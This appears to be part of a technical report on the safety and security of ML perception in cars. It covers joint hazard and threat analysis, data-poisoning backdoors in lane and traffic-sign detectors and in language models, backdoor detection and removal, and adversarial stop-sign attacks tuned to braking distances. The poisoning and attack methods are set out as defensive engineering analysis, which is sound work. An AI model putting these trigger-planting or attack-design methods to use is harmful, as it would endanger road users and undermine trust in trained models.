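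The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a functional-safety document that covers security only briefly. *New Work Item Proposal*, published by the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance that includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety". The proposal for the part with worked examples has the same wording. The abstract in DIN's entry for Part 1, which will contain the requirements, doesn't mention security. Teams that use TS 22440 will therefore probably still need a security standard for the threat analysis. Makers of industrial machinery already work this way. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) identifies which parts of the industrial security series IEC 62443 matter for safety-related control systems.

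### One joint analysis or two that exchange results

Several methods combine safety and security in a single analysis. SAHARA adds STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat, to a HARA. FMVEA extends FMEA to vulnerabilities and their effects. STPA-Sec applies STPA to attacks as well as accidents.

*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) classifies SAHARA and FMVEA as component-based, while STPA-Sec starts from the whole system and emphasises interactions. For the tampered update, an FMVEA team would probably start from the signature check and ask how it could fail or be defeated. An STPA-Sec team would start from the unsafe action, which is the car activating a model that nobody approved for it. That team could more easily identify the case of an old but validly signed model, because no component has failed in that case.

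*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) points out that STPA-Sec treats security problems as threats to safety and may overlook breaches of confidentiality. Theft of the signing key is one such breach. It harms nobody until the thief uses the key, so a team that looks only for unsafe actions might not protect the key.

The published comparisons don't establish which way of combining the two analyses finds more problems. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016), 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirement but took these beginners longer. The experiment didn't include attacks. *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security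 Systems* (2020) found seven studies that used STPA or related methods, which shows some interest in these methods but doesn't show that they work better.

Separate analyses suit the automotive standards and let each team keep its own ratings. Their weakness is that the teams have to exchange results again whenever either analysis changes. A reasonable compromise is to search for hazards and attacks together but rate them separately, so that failure rates and attack feasibility don't have to fit on one scale.

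### When safety and security measures conflict

Security teams want to close a vulnerability within days, while safety teams want to repeat their tests after every change. This conflict is more serious for a trained model than for ordinary software, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on any input. Even without retraining, SMIRK's anomaly check reduced false detections but made the system miss the construction worker far more often. A security patch released after only a few tests could have a similar side effect.

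The carmaker can often gain time without changing the model. It can revoke a stolen key, block the update server or restrict the emergency brake to conditions in which the attack doesn't work. Switching the brake off is also quick, but drivers lose its protection until the patch is ready. If attacks are already under way, a short outage or a shortened test programme may be the lesser risk. Both teams should agree in advance which tests nobody may skip and who decides.

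Safety and security also conflict when a new model turns out to be dangerous. The safety team will want to return to the previous model, but the security check blocks old versions. The manufacturer can solve this by signing the previous model again under a new version number, provided that this model doesn't contain the vulnerability that prompted the update.

Shutting down when something looks wrong is normally safe, but it also lets attackers switch the function off. If the car disabled its emergency brake after every rejected update, anyone who could send it a corrupt file could disable the brake. The shared requirement is therefore to keep the installed version running.

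Publishing test results can help attackers as well as engineers checking a system's safety. Borg and colleagues published the types of pedestrians that SMIRK misses, so other engineers can check their safety case. If the system were in a car on the road, an attacker could use the same list to decide where to start. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count validation results among the assets that need protection. A manufacturer can give assessors the full results in confidence and publish a summary, but outsiders then have to trust that the assessors looked closely.

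## Data poisoning: tracing a development-time threat

A digital signature doesn't stop data poisoning, so either someone has to notice the manipulation during development or the rest of the car has to tolerate the model's wrong output.

### Lower quality or a hidden trigger

Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes two kinds of data poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning ruins the quality of a dataset, while targeted poisoning makes the model get chosen examples wrong.

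Ordinary tests can reveal indiscriminate poisoning because it makes the model worse in general. If an attacker scattered wrong boxes through SMIRK's training images, the detector would miss more pedestrians in the verification data. But it would fail the tests only if it missed more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. SMIRK missed 3.2%, so an attacker could double the misses and the detector would still pass.

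A backdoor is a form of targeted poisoning that makes the model respond wrongly when a chosen trigger, such as an unusual object, appears in the input. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so test scores don't reflect how the model responds to it.

A backdoor can even raise a model's test score if the test data comes from the same supplier as the training data. If the attacker manipulates the data before the team splits it into training and test sets, some images with the trigger and a wrong label end up in the test set. The model's wrong answer then matches the wrong label and counts as correct.

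### Backdoors in lane and traffic-sign detection

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, planted a backdoor in four types of lane detection model. They assumed the attacker was a data vendor or labelling service that can't influence the training process and doesn't know which type of model the customer will use. The trigger is a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one fallen, in a set position beside the lane boundary. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images and changed the labels so that the lane appeared to go the wrong way.

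They tested each model on 50 ordinary images and on the same 50 with the cones added. The table gives the average angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one:

| Model | Not poisoned, cones present | 20 poisoned images, cones present | 100 poisoned images, cones present | 100 poisoned images, no cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° | 0.9° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° | 0.6° |
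| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° | 0.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° | 2.8° |

Twenty poisoned images, 0.55% of the training set, did almost as much damage as a hundred. A car that steered 23° off course would move about four metres sideways for every ten metres it drove, more than the width of a lane. In a road test, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and hit the trees beside the road. The road tests were demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed in traffic.

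In a second version of the attack, the images look normal and their labels are correct. The change appears only when the training software shrinks the images to the size the model needs. Models backdoored this way were 21° to 35° off course. A reviewer can't find this manipulation in the original files alone and also has to inspect the resized images that the model receives.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) later made the trigger less conspicuous in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, using patches of mud or single cones that blend into the scene. They poisoned 10% of the training data and assumed an attacker who knows the model. With the mud trigger, accuracy on clean images fell by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points. In 100 pictures of real cones on closed roads, the attack had a success rate of 57%, lower than in most of the digital tests.

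Object detectors seem harder to poison through data alone. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tried to make traffic signs disappear from the output of four detectors. A published method that changes only the data removed 62% of signs from one detector's output and 4% from another's. When the attacker could also change the training procedure, the rate was between 93% and 98% for all four. A carmaker that outsources training therefore takes a larger risk than one that outsources only labelling.

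Poisoning the data alone was more effective at making a detector report the wrong type of sign, but some detectors then reported both types. One detector gave 96% of signs the attacker's label and still gave 86% the correct one. Testing the detector alone can't show whether the car would then obey a stop sign, because that depends on how the conventional software handles two labels for one object.

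### From the data supplier to a collision

Suppose a carmaker uses one of Han and colleagues' lane models in a function that keeps the car in its lane, and buys both images and labels from outside. The backdoor then passes through seven steps:

| Step | What happens | Who could notice | Control | Requirement to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Someone adds cones to 20 images | The supplier's quality staff | Comparison with the original recordings | Supplier: deliver the originals and a log of all changes |
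| Labelling | The same person draws the lanes the wrong way | A second annotator | Independent relabelling of a sample | Labelling firm: record who labelled each image and don't let them choose their own |
| Training | The model links the cones to a change of direction | The ML team, if it inspects the resized images | A check that the files match the approved version | IT department: restrict and log write access to the data |
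| Evaluation | The score on ordinary images is normal | Testers who try unusual objects | Test data from another source; a scan for backdoors | Vehicle team: don't treat a good score as evidence that there is no backdoor |
| Integration | Steering software receives a false lane | Vehicle engineers | Comparison with a map and with the car's recent path | Steering software: define a safe response to a sudden change in the lane |
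| Vehicle behaviour | The car steers across the line | The driver | Limits on steering; a warning | Driver-assistance team: leave the driver enough time to correct the steering |
| Harm | The car hits oncoming traffic | Investigators | Recorded images; withdrawal of the model | Manufacturer: keep the records needed to trace the model to its data |

The first two steps offer the best chance of finding the manipulation, because the false labels are still visible there. Once the model has learned from them, the backdoor is spread across its parameters, so there is no single faulty line of code to find.

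From integration onwards, safeguards can work without anyone knowing that a backdoor exists. For example, a limit on how sharply the car may steer works the same way whether the false lane comes from an attacker or from worn road markings. But the safeguard must not depend on the same training data, since a second lane model trained on the poisoned images could fail at the same moment.

The hazard analysis also can't dismiss two cones in exactly this position as too rare to matter, since an attacker can put them there.

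### Controls outside the ML component

The ML team directly controls only training and evaluation, and the IT department usually manages access to the data used in those steps. The purchasing department chooses suppliers and negotiates their contracts. An analysis of the ML component that assumes "only approved staff can change labels" therefore sets a requirement for people in other departments, who may not know about the model.

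ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, applies the same reasoning to supply chains. Its guidance calls for buyers to know where their data came from, how it was collected and changed, and whether an attacker had a chance to interfere. For a pre-trained model, they also need to know who had access to it. ODNI adds that the consequences of poisoning have to be understood for the whole application as well as for the ML system.

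Marshall and colleagues include training data stores and the companies that supply the data in the threat analysis, and advise teams to assume that both are compromised. Their review questions include whether the team could trace a bad item to the moment it entered the dataset, isolate it and retrain the affected models. A team that can't do this has no quick way to recover from an attack, even after discovering it.

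Organisational controls can also lower the risk rating without any change to the model. On the example point scale in ISO/SAE 21434, an attack by an employee of a labelling firm would score 11, assuming a month of work (4 points), proficient skills (3), restricted knowledge of the dataset (3), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0). Feasibility would be high and, with a severe impact, the risk value would be 5. If random assignment of images and a second annotator made access difficult (10 points), the total would rise to 20, feasibility would be low and the risk value would fall to 3.

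These controls are weaker against insiders with wider access. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that people with legitimate access can insert triggers or poison datasets more easily than outsiders. In their hazard study of the underwater vehicle, Qi and colleagues list data poisoning under data collection and suggest a detector based on the data's origin. The study needs more than one entry for this threat, because an attacker can also poison honestly collected data during labelling.

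### Limits written as a share of bad data

A data requirement might read "at most 1% of labels may be wrong". This limit can be reasonable for accidental errors, because scattered mistakes partly cancel out. It is too loose for poisoning, because 1% of the lane dataset is 36 images and Han and colleagues needed to poison only 20.

Experiments on language models suggest that poisoned data should be measured by the number of documents rather than as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, and the others on half or twice that amount. The researchers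 added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, then tested whether the phrase made the trained model produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

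Limiting poisoned text to 0.001% of the training data would protect the smaller model from this attack but not the larger one. At an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the limit would allow about 71 such documents in the smaller model's training data, fewer than the number that failed. It would allow about 1,550 in the larger model's training data, six times as many as the attack needs.

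Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case in which adding clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, which reduced the poisoned share to 4.8%. A model trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce this effect.

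They also tested a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7. After training on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. The patch worked on 0 to 4 with or without the extra data, so here the clean images spread an existing backdoor to digits the attacker had not poisoned.

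Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour, and training tends to link it to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The expected strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

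L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean lists, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76. The formula reproduces the pattern, but it doesn't explain why one of their models learned the behaviour from poisoned data alone once there were 50,000 examples.

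Clean data has this effect only if it closely resembles the poisoned data and there is enough poison to begin with, about 500 lists in the German experiment. Still, the result means that a team can't make a suspicious batch safe by diluting it, or show that a supplier's batch is safe by training a model on that batch alone.

A better requirement would limit who can change the data and how:

*Every training image and label has a recorded source and a log of who changed it. No person or supplier can add or change training data without an independent check. The team tests the model trained on the complete dataset, using test data from a different source, and can remove any supplier's data and retrain.*

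The independent check should compare every file with its original recording where possible, because a sample can easily miss a small number of bad images. If 20 of 3,626 images have false lanes, a reviewer who inspects 100 at random has a 43% chance of seeing at least one. A 95% chance would require inspecting about 500. If 20 images were still enough for an attack on a dataset of a million, the reviewer would need to inspect about 139,000 for the same 95% chance.

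### From language models to perception

We don't know whether 20 images would still be enough in a dataset of a million. Han and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images but not the size of the dataset, so their results can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share of the dataset that was poisoned. Souly and colleagues varied both, but they studied text and simple behaviours such as producing gibberish or switching language. They didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows.

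There are also reasons to expect differences. A carmaker usually knows where its recordings come from, whereas developers of language models collect much of their text from the public web. The type of model matters too. Dunnett and colleagues couldn't create a reliable backdoor in some traffic-sign detectors through data alone, even when they poisoned every suitable image. Clarke and colleagues' only evidence on vision comes from a very small network that recognizes digits.

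The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply directly to a pedestrian detector. But given the language-model results, a team that wants to rely on a maximum share of poisoned images should show that the share matters rather than the absolute number. It can test this by training copies of its own model with different numbers of poisoned images at several dataset sizes.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

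Automated data inspection has worked poorly against inconspicuous triggers. Liao and colleagues gave 100 poisoned images to a model that interprets pictures and asked it to look for anomalies. It flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud.

The other option is to inspect the finished model, which was the main aim of TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Two approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters, and is fast but loses accuracy on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off a wrong response. It takes far more computing time, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach.

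Neither approach can certify that a model is clean. Detectors tuned to one kind of model often failed on another. Four detectors that had identified poisoned language models perfectly did worse on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to guessing. Lane detection has a further problem, because several well-known methods look for a suspicious output class, which a lane model does not have.

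The detectors also raised false alarms for models that nobody had attacked. These models had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and a shortcut can work like a trigger. Such alarms are a nuisance for a security team but useful to a safety team. If a harmless object makes the car lose its lane, that weakness belongs in the hazard analysis whether or not anyone planted it.

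Removal has improved recently, at least for object detectors. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues retrain a compromised detector on clean images that they have altered to provoke the kinds of error a backdoor causes. The table compares their results with Liao and colleagues' attempts to repair a lane model:

| Method | Model | Attack success afterwards | Cost |
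|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean data | Lane detector | 63.7%, down from 74.2% | 50 more passes through the data |
| Removing 50 of 512 neurons in one layer | Lane detector | 73.7%, down from 74.2% | Not reported |
| Removing 400 of the 512 | Lane detector | 15.9%, down from 74.2% | Clean accuracy falls from 74.2% to 21.2% |
| Retraining on altered images | Traffic-sign detectors | Median of 3.7%, against 65.3% for the best older method | Up to about a tenth of the clean score |

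The median success rate after the repair was 3.7% overall but still 25% for backdoors that made signs disappear, a difference that matters for safety. The method also doesn't cover backdoors that make a detector report objects that aren't there, which could cause ghost braking.

A car could instead check for triggers while it drives, but one published method needs two computationally intensive searches for every image. Dunnett and colleagues consider that much computation prohibitive, and SMIRK has only a tenth of a second per image. *ODPure* (2026) proposes cleaning the image before it reaches the detector, so the system can still use it.

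Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem, so a safety case shouldn't rest on a repaired model. If the team finds poisoned data, the more dependable remedy is to discard everything from that source and retrain, which requires records of where each piece of data came from. Retraining also has to start from parameters the team trusts, because a model built from the compromised one, or from a pre-trained model of unknown origin, may still contain a backdoor.

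## Adversarial perturbation: tracing an application-time threat

Attackers can also fool a model that nobody has poisoned. An adversarial perturbation changes only the input, so supplier checks and digital signatures don't reveal it.

### How a small change alters the output

A detector calculates a score from the brightness values in an image and reports a stop sign if the score is high enough. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each value by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. A 224 × 224 image with three colour values per pixel has about 150,000 values. If random noise moves every value up or down by 0.01, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.004.

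An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that it lowers the score. The score then falls by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5, almost 400 times as much, although no value has changed more than before. Neural networks are more complicated, but for small changes to a given image they often behave roughly like this. A detector that performs well under random noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

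### Digital and physical perturbations

A digital perturbation changes the image data after the camera has recorded it. The attacker can set every pixel exactly, and people may not notice the difference, but the attacker needs access to the car's software or to the connection between camera and computer.

A physical perturbation changes something in front of the camera, for example with stickers on a sign or lane lines projected onto the road. The attacker needs no access to the car, but the perturbation has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light, and after the printer and camera have altered the colours. It is usually visible, though people may not recognise it as an attack. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a patch that looked like an advertisement on the back of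 a truck and made the car behind overlook the truck or misjudge its distance.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, compared both kinds on a small robot car that follows a track by camera. Each trial consisted of five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack, and they ran ten trials per attack. The table gives the average deviation in the steering command, in the car's own units:

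| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time per image | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Digital perturbation, calculated in one step | 0.27 | +24% | −21% |
| Digital perturbation, calculated in ten steps | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.27 | −7% | +4% |
| Replaced steering command | 0.72 | +2% | −0.3% |

The projected lines disturbed the steering as much as the simpler digital attack did, and they required no access to the car. They put no extra load on the car's computer, so an overload monitor would not detect them. An attacker who already controls the software can do more harm by replacing the steering command, although that attack's effect varied widely between trials. On a well-protected car, digital perturbations therefore probably matter less as a threat than as an easy way to measure how weak the model is.

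The robot car drove at only one to two metres per second, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure whether it left its lane or hit anything. Their results show that attacks can change the steering of a physical vehicle, but not how often this would cause harm.

### The stop-sign study

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers published several ways to alter a stop sign so that a detector misses it. They measured success by the share of images in which the detector failed. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether a car would drive past such a sign without stopping.

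They chose three of the most effective methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, and four detectors: three versions of YOLO and one called Faster R-CNN. They printed full-size signs, set them up at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. For each of nine distance bands, they calculated the detection rate from at least 400 images:

| Distance | YOLO v2, clean | YOLO v2, RP2 | YOLO v3, clean | YOLO v3, SIB | YOLO v3, FTE | YOLO v5, clean | YOLO v5, FTE |
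|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% | 100% | 94% | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% | 100% | 90% | 87% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80% | 38% | 43% | 99% | 88% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0.6% | 89% | 48% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 52% | 4% |
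| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average share missed** | 66.4% | 71.2% | 44.5% | 53.1% | 53.3% | 26.0% | 41.0% |

Faster R-CNN missed the altered sign only beyond 40 metres, which gives an average of 5.2%.

The highest score, 71.2%, is weak evidence of the attack's effect. In five of the nine bands, YOLO v2 didn't detect the clean sign either, so a sign without any stickers scores 66.4% by the same measure. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

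Wang and colleagues then used the detection rates in a driving simulator. As the simulated car approached a stop sign, their software deleted detections at random, at the rate measured for the car's distance from the sign. The remaining detections went to a tracker, which follows objects from image to image, then to a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and to conventional speed and steering controllers. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), with ten runs at each speed from different starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

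None of the attacks caused a violation. This result applies only where the car stopped reliably for a clean sign. For YOLO v2, the detailed results cover only 25 mph.

### Why the simulated car still stopped

A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph, so it has to detect the sign before it gets that close. Detecting the sign at 5 metres is too late, and a miss at 40 metres doesn't matter if the detector finds the sign at 25.

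The tracker also fills gaps in detection. With Apollo's settings, it starts to follow an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. When the car approached the SIB sign at 30 mph, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of images between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was still following it when the car had to brake. If misses are independent, the probability of six in a row at that rate is 0.096⁶, or about one in 1.3 million.

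The simulation deletes detections at random, so its misses are independent. On a road, the same stickers stay on the sign from one image to the next, so misses probably cluster, as SMIRK's did. The tracker would then lose the sign more often than in the simulation. Ten runs is also a small sample. A car that ran the sign in a quarter of all approaches would still have about a 6% chance of stopping in all ten.

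The protection also depended on how hard the car brakes. At a gentler 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, so it has to detect the sign from a distance at which the attacks work much better. At this braking rate, the unchanged FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

The system was worse at protecting pedestrians than at handling stop signs. In the same study, an older attack using a printed T-shirt led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs.

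### Attacks designed around the whole vehicle

Wang and colleagues next redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where a missed sign determines whether the car can stop. Before the redesign, the violation rate was zero in every case in this table:

| Detector and attack | Missed at all distances, before and after | Missed at critical distances, before and after | Violations after redesign |
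|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

On average, violations rose by about 70 percentage points. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 has a lower overall score than the original attack on YOLO v2 (62% against 71%), yet it caused violations at all three speeds. The rate at critical distances predicts the car's behavior much better than the overall score does. A similar redesign of the T-shirt attack raised the average collision rate from 47% to 82%.

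These attacks assume full access to the detector, and Wang and colleagues tested the driving only in simulation. But attackers who know the detector need little more knowledge to account for the rest of the car. They can estimate the braking distance from the speed limit and basic physics. Most of the 21 attacks that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues collected required full access to the model, but almost none required inside knowledge of the surrounding system.

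Attackers can also respond to the car as it drives. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a vehicle travels ahead of the victim car, displays patterns chosen for a planned route and adjusts its position as the victim reacts. In simulation, the attack diverted the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 pairs of routes. The paper also demonstrates the attack on a small physical car.

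Newer driving models are vulnerable too. *ReasonBreak* (2026) covers two models that produce written reasoning as well as a driving path. In simulations where the car reacted to the attack, attempts to manipulate the path succeeded 72% of the time against Alpamayo1 and 48% of the time against its successor, Alpamayo1.5. A manipulated path doesn't always end in a crash, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the collision rates above.

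### Traffic-sign recognition in production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial in-car sign classifier. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), including some of the researchers behind the stop-sign study, tested four recent car models from popular brands to find out how widely such attacks work. They altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs and checked whether each car displayed them to the driver. Because they had no access to the cars' software, they designed the alterations using public detectors.

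They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public detector, with three drives each. Two combinations worked every time, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car model, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for detectors that the attacker couldn't inspect.

One possible reason is that many cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, whereas an attack that makes it detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

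In Wang and colleagues' two formulas, m is the number of stretches in the approach, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and x is the probability that the attack works in any one stretch. Hiding a sign succeeds with probability xᵐ, and faking one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. If x is 0.5 and m is 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%.

The first formula lowers the success rate of RP2 from 57% to 6.6% and that of SIB from 87% to 45% when the attacker fully knows the detector. The SIB paper's method for faking signs reaches 88% by the second formula. The memory that protects the car from hidden signs also makes it more vulnerable to fake ones, so a hazard analysis has to assess hiding and faking separately.

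Both formulas again assume independence between stretches. If an attack with x = 0.5 works either throughout an approach or not at all, it hides the sign half the time, however many stretches there are. Memory also can't fully explain the low success rate, because the one car without sign memory resisted every attack and the car that failed had sign memory.

The tests may also have made the cars look safer than they are. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave each car about 22 seconds to recognise a sign from 50 metres away. At 30 mph it would have had less than four seconds. They recorded only what the car displayed, not whether it would have braked.

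### When the system makes an error worse

In these experiments the rest of the car often corrected the detector's errors, but it can also amplify them. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, traces how an error passes through a vehicle and what each step requires. One example is a false object in a car's lidar data. Attackers find it hard to fake an object within five metres, where it would trigger hard braking directly, but easier to fake a moving object further away. If the moving object persists, the tracker accepts it, the prediction software extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes hard.

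SMIRK has a similar weakness. Because its anomaly check rejects an object permanently, an attacker would need to make a pedestrian look unusual only once. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe another attack that floods the perception software with false objects, rather than hiding real ones, until it reacts too slowly. They report a crash rate of 95%. A test that counts only missed objects would not reveal this attack.

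Tests on a full-size Volkswagen show that model scores can be misleading in both directions even without an attack. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) added 72 kinds of artificial disturbance, such as noise and raindrops, to camera and lidar data. They measured the effect on recorded data, then drove the car at 20 km/h along a street with parked vehicles, using the disturbances their computer could generate fast enough.

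The lidar software kept only 74% of its detections on average with one kind of random thinning, but the car completed the route at the highest strength. The software kept 96% with impulse noise, but the car failed at all three strengths. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles briefly disappeared and reappeared in the car's data, which may have prevented the planner from settling on a path. They made only 119 drives, so chance may explain some of the individual results.

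It is still unclear how often attacks on a model affect the whole vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues started with 9,748 papers and excluded those that reported no system-level failure. The remaining papers show, mostly in simulation, that such failures are possible, but they can't show how common they are. The team also found little research on why some attacks fail to spread.

### Writing and testing the requirements

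The stop-sign results should change what the vehicle team and the detector team tell each other. The vehicle team should give the detector team the distances at which the detector must resist attack, calculated from speed and braking, and the longest gap in detections that the tracker can fill. The detector team should report the detection rate at each distance and the lengths of runs of misses.

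For a car that approaches a stop sign at 35 mph and brakes at 6 m/s², the requirements could look like this. The figures are illustrative:

| Layer | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ML component | When an altered sign is 20 to 35 metres away, miss it in no more than five images in a row in 99% of approaches | Attacks aimed at these distances, with full access to the model |
| AI subsystem | Keep a known sign through five missed images; don't accept a new sign after a single detection | Recorded approaches that contain actual runs of misses |
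| Entire system | Stop at the line at every permitted speed and with the gentlest braking the software uses | Driving tests designed by people who know the tracker and brakes |
| Operating context | Report a sign that is on the map but that the car doesn't see | Drives past altered and covered signs |

The entire system needs a closed-loop test, which *AD²* (2026) defines as one where the software's decisions immediately affect how the car behaves. A recording can't show what happens when the car brakes late or swerves. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that runs digital and physical attacks in simulation, on the car's hardware and in a complete vehicle, so teams don't have to try every attack on a road.

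A safety case may count the tracker as protection, but it should state the conditions under which it works, including the speed, the braking rate, the tracker settings and what the attacker knows. If engineers later make the braking gentler for comfort, they need to repeat the attack tests even though the model hasn't changed. The threat analysis should also assume an attacker who designs the attack around these measures, because the failure of old attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail.

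Closed-loop tests are expensive, so teams will probably use component scores to decide which attacks to try on the whole vehicle. They should also include some randomly chosen low-scoring attacks, because the Volkswagen sometimes failed when its perception software had lost very few detections.

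## Monitors, redundancy and shared causes of failure

In the stop-sign simulations, the tracker made up for most of the detector's errors, although nobody had designed it as a defence against attacks. Engineers can also build in such protection deliberately, by putting a conventional safety function beside the ML component, checking the component's output for plausibility, watching for unfamiliar inputs, adding a different kind of sensor, or preparing a fallback such as a controlled stop. The ML component can then be less reliable than the whole product has to be, as long as the protection still works when the component fails.

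### How much safety depends on the AI

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by their role in or around a safety function (the usage level) and by how well existing functional-safety standards fit the technology (the class).

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | A network that decides whether to brake for a pedestrian |
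| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A diagnostic that reports a worn sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the logic of an emergency stop |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the emergency stop has to act |
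| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it can't affect it | A maintenance forecast on an isolated computer |

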